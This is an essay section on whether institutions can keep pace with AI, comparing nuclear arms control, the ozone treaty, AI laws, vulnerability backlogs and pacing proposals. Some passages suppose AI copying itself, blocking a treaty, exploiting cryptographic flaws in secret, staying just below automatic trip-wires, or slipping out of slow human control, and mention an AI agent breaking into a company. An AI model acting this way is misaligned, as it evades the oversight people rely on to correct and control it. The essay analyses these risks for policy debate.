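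### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the United States used atomic bombs against Japan. The United States had proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while only the Americans had the bomb. By 1968 five countries had nuclear weapons, and the treaty let those countries keep them.

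Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported in May 1985 that the layer was thinning drastically over Antarctica each spring. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the use of CFCs, the gases responsible, in products such as refrigerators and spray cans.

This is partly because the work had begun long before 1985. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments signed a general treaty on the ozone layer two months before the British report. Counting from 1974, the lag was 13 years instead of two.

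The incentives also favoured agreement. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. Countries gained little by staying out, because the protocol restricted their trade in CFCs with members. Negotiators first agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs, then moved to a full phase-out in 1990 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Collingridge recommended this kind of adjustable policy.

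Nuclear weapons provided their owners with a kind of security that nothing else could, and a country that gave them up risked domination by one that cheated. A few companies make the most capable AI models, as a few companies made CFCs. But AI has a more important similarity to nuclear weapons, which is that governments and companies fear what a rival might do with a lead.

AI may be even harder to control than the bomb. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, enforcing the nuclear treaty has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. The main techniques for building AI, they note, are well known. Rivals can match the most capable models within months.

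The nuclear treaty did some good despite coming late. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But the world came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, before there was a treaty, and may have survived partly by luck. A 23-year delay might be much more dangerous with AI because, unlike a bomb, an AI could copy itself or try to prevent a treaty.

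### The first AI laws

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. American states began later but moved faster. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the state laws in the table, which apply to large developers of the most capable models.

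| Law | Main requirements | Became law | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses | 2024 | February 2025 |
| | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | | August 2025 |
| | Duties for high-risk uses | | Originally August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | September 2025 | January 2026 |
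| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The lag can continue after a law passes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. On that schedule, the first of these rules would apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. California's law took effect three months after the governor signed it, but it requires much less. Companies have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to build or release a model.

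AI has meanwhile advanced quickly. Amodei points out that four years ago it could hardly write a usable line of code, and now it does most of the programming at the leading companies. Progress may also be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

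Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, it will arrive before the first audit that Illinois requires. But their forecasts have shifted. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only an even chance of its arriving before 2029.

A law that requires companies to report incidents or submit to audits applies to next year's models as well as this year's, so legislators do not need to write a new one for every release. Comparing the number of new models with the number of new laws would therefore exaggerate how far the law lags behind technology. A reporting or audit law goes out of date only if the danger starts to come from something it does not cover, such as a model that a company uses internally and never sells.

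### Software flaws and weakened encryption

Computer security provides more precise measurements, because people record when they find and fix each flaw. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (November 2026). About 4% of these were marked as fixed. An AI can search many programs at once, but someone has to check that each flaw is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it.

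The backlog doesn't directly measure danger, because many of the reports may be recent and attackers never use most flaws. Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. But if the number of flaws doubles and that share stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many. To tell whether defenders are catching up, one would also need to know how long a typical repair takes and whether the backlog is growing.

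In a more serious case, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first and see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch to these standards several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their most important systems. They are also restricting access to the research, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

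Anthropic and seven other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, issued the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) three days earlier. It supports the government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible but gives no deadline.

Such changes are usually slower. In 2005 Chinese cryptographers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that websites used to prove their identity, but the main web browsers did not stop accepting it until 2017. The companies can move quickly now because a replacement already exists and, as with the ozone layer, much of the work was done before the emergency. American officials, worried about quantum computers, began looking for a replacement in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024.

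Two rich AI companies are also a poor guide to how fast everyone else will switch. A hospital with old equipment may take years, and attackers can look for whoever switches last. They can also copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they know how, so switching later will not protect those messages. The government learned of the weaknesses early because the companies chose to report them. A hostile state, or an AI that wanted to use the weaknesses itself, would have given no such warning.

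### Slowing AI down instead

Developers could slow their work if institutions cannot keep up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

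In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the pause. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects this to require an international agreement.

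Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The paper's estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

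*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. After an AI agent broke into the company Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this would take predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of decisions that companies make as they go along.

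Amodei now wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. A law could bind every company in a country, but legislators would first have to pass it, and they are part of the slow institutions the plan is meant to make up for.

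### How slow institutions might protect people

Narayanan and Kapoor think people who worry about institutional lag overlook that slow institutions also slow down AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Invention can be sudden, but they argue that most benefits and risks come from use, and that people and organisations took decades to adjust to electricity, computers and the internet.

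"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. It describes a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. The paper also describes a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their mistakes.

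Even in ordinary offices, people use AI less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, regulators have time to see what goes wrong. Careless companies may also lose business. The self-driving car company Cruise took a more aggressive approach than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

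Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and do not think this protection depends on keeping AI weak. They think people can use audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs to stop it from acquiring dangerous power. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI. They also predicted that it would do little better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI that raised more for charity than professional canvassers is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider small donations a poor test.

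The economy has so far behaved much as they expected. In their 2026 essay, they note that American growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5%. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. More than a billion people already use today's models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even a slow change can be unlike anything earlier technologies caused.

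Whether lag protects people depends largely on whether a new product is allowed before anyone has made a decision about it. A company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps it off the market. The chokepoints in Luuk's simulations worked the same way. But a company can release most software unless a law forbids it, so a slow legislature leaves people exposed. The American state laws on AI mostly still let companies release systems without prior approval.

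Some users of AI also skip the slow stages. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company or wait for regulators before doing harm. They left military AI out of their original argument. AI companies are another exception, since they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. If a dangerous system first appears inside one, slow adoption by hospitals and factories will not delay it.

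To counter misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting AI. Governments could pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures would work no matter who built the AI. But they require many agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, after decades of accumulating procedures and people who can block a decision. Their alternative therefore depends on the same institutions that, according to premise 4, will be too slow.

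### Overseers fifty times slower than what they oversee

The physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that people could control a superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that meaningful control would require people to be able to understand the AI, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that a superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to control in these ways, even if it meant well.

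He compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, so a year of its work feels to her like a week. Clark explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff cannot wait for her answers, so they find well-meaning ways to work around her until the company is running itself. Nobody rebels, but she no longer decides anything important. The gap with AI could be wider, since superintelligent systems might run hundreds of times faster than people, according to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Even for a system only fifty times faster, a century would pass between sessions of a legislature that met every two years, as most American states' legislatures did in Ogburn's day.

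However, the executive loses control only because her staff can act without her. If the bank will not release money without her signature, they have to wait, however fast they work. The trading pauses introduced in 2010 work similarly. Computers trade far faster than people can follow, but an automatic rule halts trading when prices move too sharply, which gives people time to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactors, where simple automatic systems handle anything that needs a quick reaction and people control the plant as a whole.

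Such rules work best when people can specify the danger in advance. A fall in share prices is easy to define and measure, but an AI quietly gaining influence may not set off any alarm. An AI that had learned the rule could also stay just below the limit. Competition would tempt companies to remove the delays, so the requirement would have to apply to all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be profitable, but this financial pressure, like buyers' distrust, protects people only from mistakes that the company notices and pays for.

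Overseers could also use AI to keep up. AI can already read far more records than any inspector, and the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every attempt to cheat. But the AI that managed Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had many of the same blind spots. Overseers who work more slowly than their AI assistants have to trust the assistants' summaries, so their control is only as good as their ability to check the assistants' work.

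AI could shorten delays most where skilled labour is scarce, as with the thousands of unfixed flaws, since a system that finds a flaw can often suggest a repair. It would help less where people disagree. Faster drafting, for example, would not have resolved the Soviet Union's objections to nuclear inspections in 1946. Legislatures are also slow partly because hearings, elections and court challenges give people a say in the result. A government could make laws much faster by letting AI skip these steps, but its citizens would then lose some of the control over government that they were trying to protect from AI.
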